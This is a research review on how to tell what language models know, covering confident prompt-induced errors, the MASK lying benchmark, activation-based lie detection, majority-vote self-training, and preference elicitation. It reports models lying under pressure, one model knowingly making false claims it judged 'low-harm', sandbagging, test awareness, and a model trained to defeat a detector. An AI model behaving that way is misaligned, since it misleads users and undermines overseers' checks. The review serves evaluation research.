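Agreement between samples often suggests that an answer is correct, but a model can be confident in different answers under different prompts. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in three steps, using open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

1. Establish knowledge. The model answers a question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5, after three worked examples. It counts as knowing the fact only if all six answers match the key.
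2. Change the prompt. The researchers add a short text before the question and record the greedy answer. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project.
3. Measure certainty. If the new answer is wrong, they calculate the probability of its first token, that token's lead over the next most probable one, and the semantic entropy of repeated answers.

The threshold for each certainty measure was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, prompt and measure, 10–40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold.

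The threshold for "high certainty" can be low. For Mistral-7B with the child prompt, it was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about a fifth of the model's errors exceeded it. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

Another of the prompts contained deliberate spelling mistakes and described a student called Bob, who was less able than his friend and needed only half marks, so a wrong answer could be a reasonable imitation of Bob. The successor study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), therefore added prompts that asked for accurate answers, as well as 56 realistic prompts, such as ordinary requests for help. In a small survey, people rated the realistic prompts as neutral.

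Even these harmless prompts produced errors. Across all the prompt types, models gave wrong answers on 3–14% of the facts they had known. When the prompt included an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Under the realistic prompts, models made 9–43% of their errors on known facts with high certainty.

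That range is a share of the errors, not of all known facts. Under the realistic prompts, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to about 5% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers it knew. About 18% of those errors had high certainty by the first-token measure, or roughly 1% of the known facts. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the corresponding figure was about 4%.

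The added text may not be the only cause. The knowledge test included three worked examples, while the changed prompts included one. Without a test that used one example and no added text, the experiment can't separate the two effects. It still shows that the same model can answer the same question differently when the rest of the prompt changes.

The high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. With Llama on TriviaQA in the first study, 27% of the high-certainty errors that occurred under at least one of two prompts occurred under both, compared with 4% when the same number of errors was selected at random. Of the methods Simhi and colleagues tried for withholding uncertain answers, the one that measured disagreement between samples missed the most errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) likewise found that uncertainty-based detectors track consistency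 more than correctness, although it tested only multiple-choice questions.

### Claims about knowledge based on outputs alone

A majority answer depends on the prompt as well as the model. For some facts, a model could give one answer in every sample under one prompt and a different answer in every sample under another. Sampling would correctly identify the most common answer for each prompt, and neither answer would better represent what the model "really" believes.

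If a model consistently gives a correct answer that would be hard to guess, researchers can reasonably claim that it has information about the fact, even if it fails on other prompts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a suitable prompt might bring out some of the hidden knowledge found with probes. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), rewarding a model for its own rare correct answers made it recall those facts reliably, which suggests that it had the facts before the training.

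It is harder to show that a model lacks a fact, because another prompt might still get the model to state it. For 0.8% of the facts, GPT-5 failed both encoding tasks but passed all four recall questions with reasoning. It may have worked out the answers from other information, or the encoding tasks may have missed facts it had stored.

A model can also know only part of what a question asks for. On questions with several documented answers, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found that the three strongest models gave at least one of them in more than 97% of cases but often left others out. A majority vote that returns one answer cannot reveal such gaps.

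*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model can rely on different parameters for the same fact in different tasks. A model that can name a band's bassist but not the bassist's band may therefore have stored what it needs to answer only one of the two questions. It may instead have stored a single fact that only one of the questions retrieves, and its outputs alone can't show which explanation is right.

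A claim that a model knows a fact across different phrasings is easier to test, but it applies only to the phrasings the researchers tried. Under Calderon and colleagues' definitions, adding an encoding task can only increase the number of facts that count as encoded, and adding a recall question can only reduce the number that count as known. The percentages for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 therefore depend on the researchers' choice of two encoding tasks and four recall questions.

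## Tests in which the model has a reason not to say what it knows

Suppose one model has learned a common misconception, and another knows the correct answer but has instructions to hide it. On a question with four options, both choose the same wrong option in all 100 samples. Their answer distributions are identical, so no calculation on the samples can show which model knows the answer.

Scores across many questions sometimes show whether a model lacks knowledge or is withholding it. Guessing among four options gives about 25% correct answers, so a model that scores 2% must be able to identify the correct answers to avoid them. But a model could also withhold only some answers and score like a weaker model. Developers who test for dangerous abilities therefore may not be able to tell from a low score whether the model lacks the ability or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They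 then need other evidence, such as answers to a different prompt or the model's internal activations.

### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Each of the 1,500 items has a proposition whose truth is known, neutral questions about it, and a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to make a false statement, such as a request for a misleading press release.

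1. Apply pressure. The model responds once to the pressure prompt.
2. Ask neutrally. The researchers ask a direct question about the proposition three times, without the pressure. If the answers differ, the model counts as having no belief.
3. Check related answers. For yes/no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If either answer conflicts with the first three, the model again counts as having no belief.
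4. Compare. A second model works out which position each response takes on the proposition. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief is a lie.

Scale AI helped create the MASK benchmark, and its *MASK* leaderboard gives the example question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. A pressure prompt could be a request for a leaflet to attract visitors who hope to see one. The table shows some possible results.

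| Neutral answers | Related answers | Leaflet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no, no | consistent | promises mammoths | lie |
| No, no, no | consistent | states that there are none | honest |
| No, no, no | consistent | avoids the subject | evasion |
| No, yes, no | not needed | promises mammoths | no belief |
| Yes, yes, yes | consistent | promises mammoths | honest but inaccurate |

Three of the leaflets make the same false promise, but only the first is a lie.

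Requiring three matching answers is stricter than a majority vote, which would return "no" in the fourth row. A model that answers "no" with probability 0.8 gives three matching answers 52% of the time. Three random yes/no guesses match 25% of the time, and if the guesses on the two related questions are also independent, about 6% of guessed beliefs pass every check.

### Results for older and newer models

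The table gives some of Ren and colleagues' results as percentages of items. On items counted in neither the "honest" nor the "lie" column, the model either evaded or had no belief. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's belief was true.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Lie in at least one of ten runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
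| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

The tiny Llama model lied least of all the models tested, but on 73% of the items it evaded the question or had no belief. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of items without a lie, so this model scored 86.9, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to have lower honesty scores. When they left out items on which a model had no belief, this relationship weakened for single runs and disappeared for ten runs.

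The ten-run results also show that GPT-4o tends to repeat its lies on the same items. It lied at least once in ten runs on only 63% of items, whereas a 44.5% chance of lying on every item would have produced at least one lie on almost all of them. On the items where it lied, it must therefore have done so in about 70% of the runs, on average. A majority vote under the pressure prompt would return the false statement on many of these items, even though the model gives a different answer when asked neutrally.

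Scores for later models vary widely. As of September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning avoided lying 95.3% of the time on Scale AI's 500 unpublished items, a late-2024 version of GPT-4o 60.1%, and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 44.5%. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts only items with both a clear belief and a clear statement, and reports 93.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning, 50.9% for GPT-4o and 45.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

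The two sets of scores agree on the ranking but not on the size of the problem. Scale AI reports that evasions and cases of no belief make up about 25–35% of responses. Removing them would lower DeepSeek-V3's score on its leaderboard to about 26% at most, far below Shanghai AI Lab's 45.2%. The choice of items or the judging must therefore affect the scores too. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic labels on 86.4% of them.

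For newer models, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of about 45% for the model it describes and 88.3% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. Scores have not risen with every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate for that model than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

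Anthropic attributes the decline to system prompts that asked for false claims, for example that the moon landing was fake. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5.1 identified the claim as false but complied, partly because it judged the response "low-harm". This reasoning is more direct evidence of knowledge than an answer to a neutral question, because the same run contains both the correct judgement and the false statement.

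### Whether a consistent neutral answer is a belief

Ren and colleagues define a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently when it is under no pressure to lie. But a model may answer a neutral prompt consistently only because it learned that answer as a default in training. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that models trained to refuse some requests may deny having abilities that they show in other contexts. If a model gave such a denial every time, MASK's procedure would record it as a belief.

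The same problem arises if a model also withholds a fact in the neutral runs. MASK would then record the model's false answer as its belief and classify the same answer under pressure as honest. It can therefore detect withholding only if the model stops withholding when the pressure is removed.

The pressure prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up this claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the false statement would not be a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this in MASK by excluding prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

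The model may also treat the prompt as fiction. In one MASK item, the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as in a story. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users, although the question may have drawn the models' attention to signs of a test.

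The possibility that a model is role-playing is a stronger reason to doubt that its false statement is a lie than to doubt that it knows the fact. A lie requires an intention to mislead, which MASK builds into its scenarios but does not check for in each response. A model that writes a false line for a character may still have the correct information.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled honest or a lie. About two thirds of those cases were lies, so a model that always said it had lied would match about 67% of the labels. The result gives the labels some support. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o recognized the statement as false while writing it, because the model may have checked the statement only when asked about it.

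Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding, based on the model's internal states, that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic did not report how much this changed the model's behaviour. The figure comes from simulated scenarios, not short factual questions, so it can't be used to estimate how often such awareness affects a neutral MASK answer.

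### Reading which answer a model recognizes

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, September 2026) adapts a forensic method, the Concealed Information Test, to a model's internal activations. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger physical response to the true one. Dingeto uses the activations to look for the answer option that the model "recognizes" as correct.

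1. Calibrate. Take questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide the answer. For each, subtract the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the correct option. Average these differences to get a list of weights, w.
2. Score. On a new question, read the hidden state hⱼ at the last token of each option and calculate w·hⱼ.
3. Choose. Take the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognizes, whatever answer it writes.

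If options A to D score 0.2, 1.1, −0.3 and 0.4, the readout returns B even if the model answers D.

Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs neither a separate honest model nor an outside set of labelled statements. Calibrating it still requires a setting where the model answers honestly and a way to tell which answers are correct. For Gemma-2-9B, ten calibration questions were enough to recover the hidden answer with an accuracy of 0.82.

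The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights the answer positions equally, so always choosing the same letter scores 0.25, the same as chance. Unlearning is further training intended to remove knowledge from a model.

| Models | Known answers | Unknown answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight open models instructed to hide answers | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B trained to withhold answers | 0.85 | 0.30 |
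| Two withholding models built by other researchers | 0.90 and 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B after unlearning | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |

The readout therefore finds the correct answer much more often when the model knows it, even if the model writes a different one. Dingeto also tested whether the model uses this signal. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random changes of the same kind. This suggests that the signal can influence the answer, although it usually didn't determine it.

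After unlearning, recognition fell to about the level for questions the model had never been able to answer. The effect was strongest in the targeted subject. Unlearning only cybersecurity lowered recognition of cybersecurity answers to 0.34, while recognition fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. In another model, Zephyr-7B, recognition of biology answers fell from 0.91 only to about 0.5.

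A low reading after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. One of the unlearning methods disrupts the model's internal representations of the material, which may stop the readout from working without removing everything the model stored. Dingeto accepts that a little further training can restore some of the lost knowledge. The readout also gives the same result for a fact the model has lost and one it never learned.

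### Individual answers and open questions

It is harder to tell whether the model knew the right answer when it gave a particular wrong one than these averages suggest. For the Gemma model trained to withhold answers, the readout separated answers the model was withholding from answers it didn't know with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for signals based only on the model's outputs. This version of the test also requires a copy of the model from before the change that made it withhold answers.

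Outputs can be just as informative as the readout when a model hides its knowledge poorly. The two models built by other researchers gave wrong answers with low confidence. On these models, the output signals had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86, and the readout had 0.89 and 0.85. Repeated sampling might also detect this low confidence, because low-confidence answers tend to vary between runs. When a model withheld answers confidently, the output signals fell towards chance, but the readout still worked.

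The method needs a list of possible answers, which Dingeto built from the model's own samples for open questions. On TriviaQA, with a model that was not withholding anything, the readout chose the correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 56% for self-consistency. This test included only questions whose samples contained both a correct and a wrong answer, so it left out questions where every sample was correct and self-consistency would have been right.

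For a model trained to withhold answers, the list included samples from a condition in which the model answered normally, so an auditor would need to be able to create that condition. The readout chose the correct answer 74% of the time, but a method that used only the text of the answers reached 68%. Much of the readout's success may therefore come from the correct answer looking the most relevant.

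The models that withheld answers in these experiments were all open models that researchers had instructed or modified to do so, and several of the results come from a single training run. The experiments do not show how well the readout would work on a model that began withholding answers without anyone intending it. Dingeto also tested a model trained against the readout. Recognition of questions the model could still answer correctly fell to the level for unknown questions. A low reading is therefore evidence of missing knowledge only if training has not taught the model to defeat the test.

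## Experiments that train a model on its own majority answers

Researchers can also use a majority answer as a training label, training the model to give that answer more often. Because this training rewards agreement, a high agreement rate afterward is harder to interpret.

### How test-time reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with the model's own majority answer. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without seeing the correct answers.

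1. Sample. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. Vote. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Reward. The researchers keep 32 of the solutions. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question. It makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.
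5. Repeat. The updated model writes new solutions, which produce a new label.

The table gives the accuracy of a single sample, in percent, before and after training on each benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
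| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some improvement is unsurprising, because when the most common answer is correct, making it more common brings the accuracy of a single sample closer to that of the vote. But after the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on AMC, a single sample was over 20 points more accurate than a majority vote over 16 samples had been before training. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so it didn't just memorize its own majority answers.

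It is less clear how much mathematics the models learned. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level. A model that does worse on easy problems than on medium ones is probably failing for some reason other than the mathematics. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and many may have been cut off at the 3,072-token limit. After training on these problems, the average length fell to 624 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.2%. Training on majority answers can teach a model to finish its solutions without adding any knowledge, because a solution that never reaches an answer can't match the majority answer.

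### Why a wrong label can produce mostly correct rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. A reward is correct if a right answer gets 1 or a wrong answer gets 0. Even when the label is wrong, any wrong answer that differs from it still correctly gets 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit". This happens often when wrong answers vary widely, and here the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples.

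Suppose five of 32 samples give the same wrong answer, which becomes the label, two give the correct answer, and the other 25 give various other wrong answers. Those 25 get a reward of 0, as they should, so 78% of the rewards are correct. But the five samples that match the label get positive rewards and the two correct samples get 0, so the update makes a wrong answer more probable on this question.

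The 92% figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the model was right in about 13% of its samples. A rule that gave every sample a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, but it would teach the model nothing, since no sample would be above average. The useful training probably comes from the questions with correct labels, and what the model learns from them may carry over to the other questions.

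Lucky hits become rare when many of the wrong answers are the same. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of 32 samples in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and four give other wrong answers. Only those last four, 12.5% of the samples, get the right reward. In their experiments, 95.5% of the rewards during training were correct for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share was 74.8% on AMC and 61.4% on AIME 2024, far below the 92% that Zuo and colleagues measured there with a different model.

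### How a wrong answer takes over

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a wrong answer has probability 0.45 and the correct answer has probability 0.40. For simplicity, assume each update multiplies the majority answer's probability by 1.5 and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the wrong answer wins every vote, the distribution changes as follows.

| Updates | Leading wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
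|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When the majority answer is wrong, each update makes it more likely to win the next vote. Once all the samples agree, they all get the same reward, so the question produces no further updates and nothing pushes the model back towards the correct answer.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) call this "false-popular mode collapse" in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the share of majority answers that were wrong on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 rose sharply with difficulty. Training also helps less as difficulty rises. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

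Training a model on its own majority answers can also make it worse. When Liao and colleagues tried this on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%. Each puzzle has only four possible answers, so wrong votes are split among at most three, and one of those can more easily win. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when a logic solver checked the solutions and those that passed counted for more in the vote.

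A model trained this way may also stop producing correct answers that it could have learned to give reliably. After Shen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on AMC with majority labels, a single sample was right 49.5% of the time, and at least one of 32 samples was right on 50.0% of the problems. The model therefore solved half of the problems on almost every sample and never solved the rest. The same model trained with true labels reached 88.2% with one sample and 95.0% with 32. Training with true labels can reward only answers that the model produces, so the model could probably have learned to give many of the missing answers.

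### Rising agreement without rising accuracy

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 using either majority labels or true labels, and tracked the average share of samples that gave the majority answer. This share rose much faster with majority labels. With those labels it soon approached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at about the same time, around step 125. Accuracy rose from 7.5% before training to 22.1% with majority labels and 62.7% with true labels.

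The 40-point gap probably overstates the harm done by wrong labels. The exam has only 30 problems, and the model was trained and tested on the same ones, so it could memorize the answers from the true labels. For Qwen3-8B, the two methods ended only about 1 point apart, at 33.0% and 34.1%.

Yang, Xia and colleagues object to the favourable reading of lucky hits. In their view, the model learns that consistent answers earn a reward whether or not they are correct. Both accounts can be right at different stages, since lucky hits require scattered answers and training makes answers less scattered. The researchers also weighted the vote by the model's confidence and reduced the influence of questions with very few distinct answers. Agreement rose more slowly and ended lower, but these changes did not supply the correct labels, and accuracy reached only 23.5%.

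### A wrong mode or an unlucky sample

A majority label can be wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because chance gave the most votes to some other answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (November 2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these causes for questions with two possible answers. If V is the probability that the vote misses the mode, then

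P(wrong label) = V if the mode is correct, and 1 − V if the mode is wrong

As with any majority vote, more samples reduce V, so they help in the first case and do harm in the second.

With a small sample, a few lucky early draws can therefore lead the model to settle on the correct answer even when a wrong one starts out more likely. In the example where a wrong answer leads by 0.45 to 0.40, the correct answer wins about a third of majority votes over 64 samples. If it wins the first vote, the update puts it ahead by 0.50 to 0.38, and further training will tend to make the correct answer nearly unanimous.

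The experiments fit this account. When Wang, Wang and colleagues increased the number of samples from 16 to 64 for a small Qwen model on AMC, the labels varied less and accuracy improved more steadily. But they also describe a run on the 2025 AIME in which Qwen2.5-1.5B's labels were almost all wrong throughout. The average share of samples giving the majority answer approached 100%, while accuracy fell from an already low 0.8% to zero.

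The same model lost much more on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, where training on majority votes lowered its accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what guessing would give with ten options per question. Strengthening the original majority answer to each question would be unlikely to cause such a large fall, so training on some questions probably damaged the answers to others. For example, a model that always chose the same letter would give the same answer in every sample, earn every reward and be right about 10% of the time. But Qwen2.5-7B improved from 72.4% to 76.1% on the same questions.

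Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that, without outside information, it is generally impossible to tell when a model's most common answer is wrong. Their method updates the model more cautiously when the majority is weak. It matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 tests, but it can't detect when a strong majority is wrong, and it failed in the 2025 AIME test with Qwen2.5-1.5B. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a stricter threshold for accepting a majority label and adds labels for answers that are probably wrong. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most later versions of majority-answer training still rely on how often an answer appears.

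### The case for training models to be consistent

Consistency can also mean that a model's answers to different questions fit together. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (August 2026), Pres, Li and colleagues argue that developers should train for this directly. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, but some faults are visible only across several answers. For example, if a model changes its answer to a factual question after the user states an opinion, each answer may look reasonable by itself.

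One proposed function takes a set of related questions with the model's answers and gives 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. The model should give matching answers to two phrasings of one question, and it should not accept both of two contradictory statements. The model is then trained to raise its average score. The same approach could reward a model for describing its own behaviour accurately, for example by predicting which requests it would refuse.

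One objection is that this only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to specify which answers should fit together. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers conflict is often easier than writing the right answer to either question. Another objection is that a model could avoid contradictions by hardly committing to anything. They acknowledge this risk and recommend combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. They also concede that consistency could reduce accuracy somewhat, without saying how much, but think a more predictable model might be worth the loss.

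Strong pressure to be consistent could also lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognize tests and behave strategically. Pres and colleagues don't consider this risk decisive, because a model that describes its own behaviour reliably should be easier to audit. That reply depends on the descriptions being honest, and they acknowledge that consistency alone doesn't guarantee honesty. They also cite evidence that consistency training can make models agree with users more, which is one of the faults it is meant to fix.

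Their proposal is better protected against false majorities than test-time reinforcement learning, because it keeps a separate objective based on real data or outside rewards. Checking logical relations between questions can also expose errors that repeated sampling cannot, since two contradictory answers can't both be true. But a consistent set of false answers gets the same score as a set of true ones, so the check would miss a misconception that is consistent with the model's other answers.

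### Comparing agreement between differently trained models

Suppose a model answers one question correctly with probability 0.45 and gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.40, and on a second question these probabilities are reversed. If the leading answer wins every vote, ten updates like those in the earlier example raise the expected agreement rate in a large sample from 45% to 98% on both questions. Average single-sample accuracy rises from 42.5% to about 50%. A vote over many samples still gets the first question right and the second wrong.

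Someone who trusts only answers with at least 80% agreement would reject both of the original model's answers but accept both of the trained model's, including the wrong one. The agreement rate more than doubled after training, but the model still favours the same two answers, and the rate still doesn't show which one is correct.

A model with 98% agreement therefore doesn't necessarily know more than one with 60%. The difference may come from how developers trained the two models. Agreement can also differ without further training. Althoubi, for example, found that wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was switched on. Training with true labels raises agreement too, so researchers can't tell from a high rate which kind of label produced it. To compare two models, they need to check how often each one is right at a given level of agreement, using questions with known answers,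 and repeat the check after either model is trained further.

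## Repeated questions about opinions and choices with no correct answer

Researchers also repeatedly ask models questions that have no correct answer, such as whether the model would rather receive a kayak or a horse. They treat how often the model gives each answer as the result. If a model chooses the kayak in 90 of 100 samples, they may conclude that it prefers the kayak, but the model may have chosen it only because it was listed first.

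### From repeated choices to a utility scale

The usual method is forced choice. Researchers describe two outcomes in the prompt, label them A and B, and instruct the model to answer with one letter.

1. Ask. Sample the prompt several times, then swap the two outcomes and sample again.
2. Count. Calculate how often the model chose each outcome, whichever letter it had.
3. Fit. Give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the differences in utility reproduce the choice frequencies as closely as possible.

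A common way to do the fitting is a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0, each with variance 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 66%, and the first over the third 84%. Researchers can therefore fit the utilities to some pairs and test them on others. If the model usually chose x over y, y over z, and z over x, no set of utilities could fit its choices.

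### How a habit of position can look like indifference

Suppose a model chooses the first option 90% of the time, whatever that option is. The table compares how often this model and three others choose the kayak.

| Model | Kayak first | Kayak second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habit, no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Habit of choosing the first option | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Preference for the kayak | 90% | 90% | 90% |
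| Same habit, weaker preference for the kayak | 97% | 31% | 64% |

If a researcher always listed the kayak first, a model with only a habit of picking the first option and a model with only a preference for the kayak would both choose the kayak 90% of the time. More samples would only measure that 90% more precisely. Averaging over both orders separates these two models, but the model with the strong habit then averages 50%, the same as a model with no habit or preference.

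The average can also understate a real preference. In the last row, the habit favours the first option by 9 to 1 and the preference favours the kayak by 4 to 1, so without the habit the model would choose the kayak 80% of the time. If these odds multiply, the kayak's combined odds are 36 to 1 when it comes first and 4 to 9 when it comes second, and the model chooses it only 64% of the time on average.

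Models can have strong habits of choosing by position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. They chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. Ding found a similar problem with factual questions by shuffling the answer options.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found cases of false indifference. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, written in Korean, and drew 20 answers with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in both orders, so each option averaged exactly 50% across the two orders. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options changed places and chose the same option 93% of the time.

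Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, compared with about six expected from random choices. These answers came through Anthropic's subscription software. The number fell to seven when the researchers used the company's programming interface directly, and to four with reasoning switched on. They also scored how one-sided the choices were, from 0 for an even split on every dilemma to 1 for always choosing the same option. Opus's score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 with direct access and was 0.64 with reasoning, so much of its apparent neutrality came from how the researchers had accessed the model. Won and colleagues don't regard the higher scores as the model's true values. They recommend that researchers who report an average also report how often the model sticks to one letter.

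### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choice to compare 500 outcomes across 23 models. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. In most experiments, they sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and averaged the results over both orders of the options. The outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones, mainly pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities.

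Larger models had more coherent preferences. The probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, while coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' remaining choices more accurately. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

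Some of the rankings were disturbing. By comparing utilities for different numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They point out that the model might deny such a preference if asked directly.

They also found that even leading models sometimes choose an option because of its position, and they interpret this as a way to express indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, but it chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the utilities fit better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that position mattered most when two options had similar utilities.

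A fixed tendency to choose the first option could also explain this evidence, without "A" meaning "I don't mind". It would decide the close choice, but a strong preference would outweigh it in the other two. Averaging would still improve the fit, because it removes part of the tendency's effect. The car example shows that GPT-4o responds to the amount of money, but the results for Opus show that a repeated letter can't be taken as a sign of indifference in general.

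### Answers that change with the format

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had already raised doubts about such questionnaires. They tested ten models on the Political Compass Test, whose 62 propositions allow degrees of agreement or disagreement but no neutral answer. When not told to pick an option, even the most compliant model gave a valid answer only about three quarters of the time, and several models never did. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion.

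The wording of the prompt also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and a Mistral model on 14. Röttger and colleagues used temperature 0, which can make small shifts in probability look large. The models' general leaning was more stable than their individual answers, as both stayed in the same left-libertarian quarter of the political map under every wording.

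*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found similar instability in five later models. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often changed the results by more than countries typically differ in human surveys. In a simulated hiring task, the models' preferences between cover letters written in different cultural styles changed when the prompt asked for reasons first or called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

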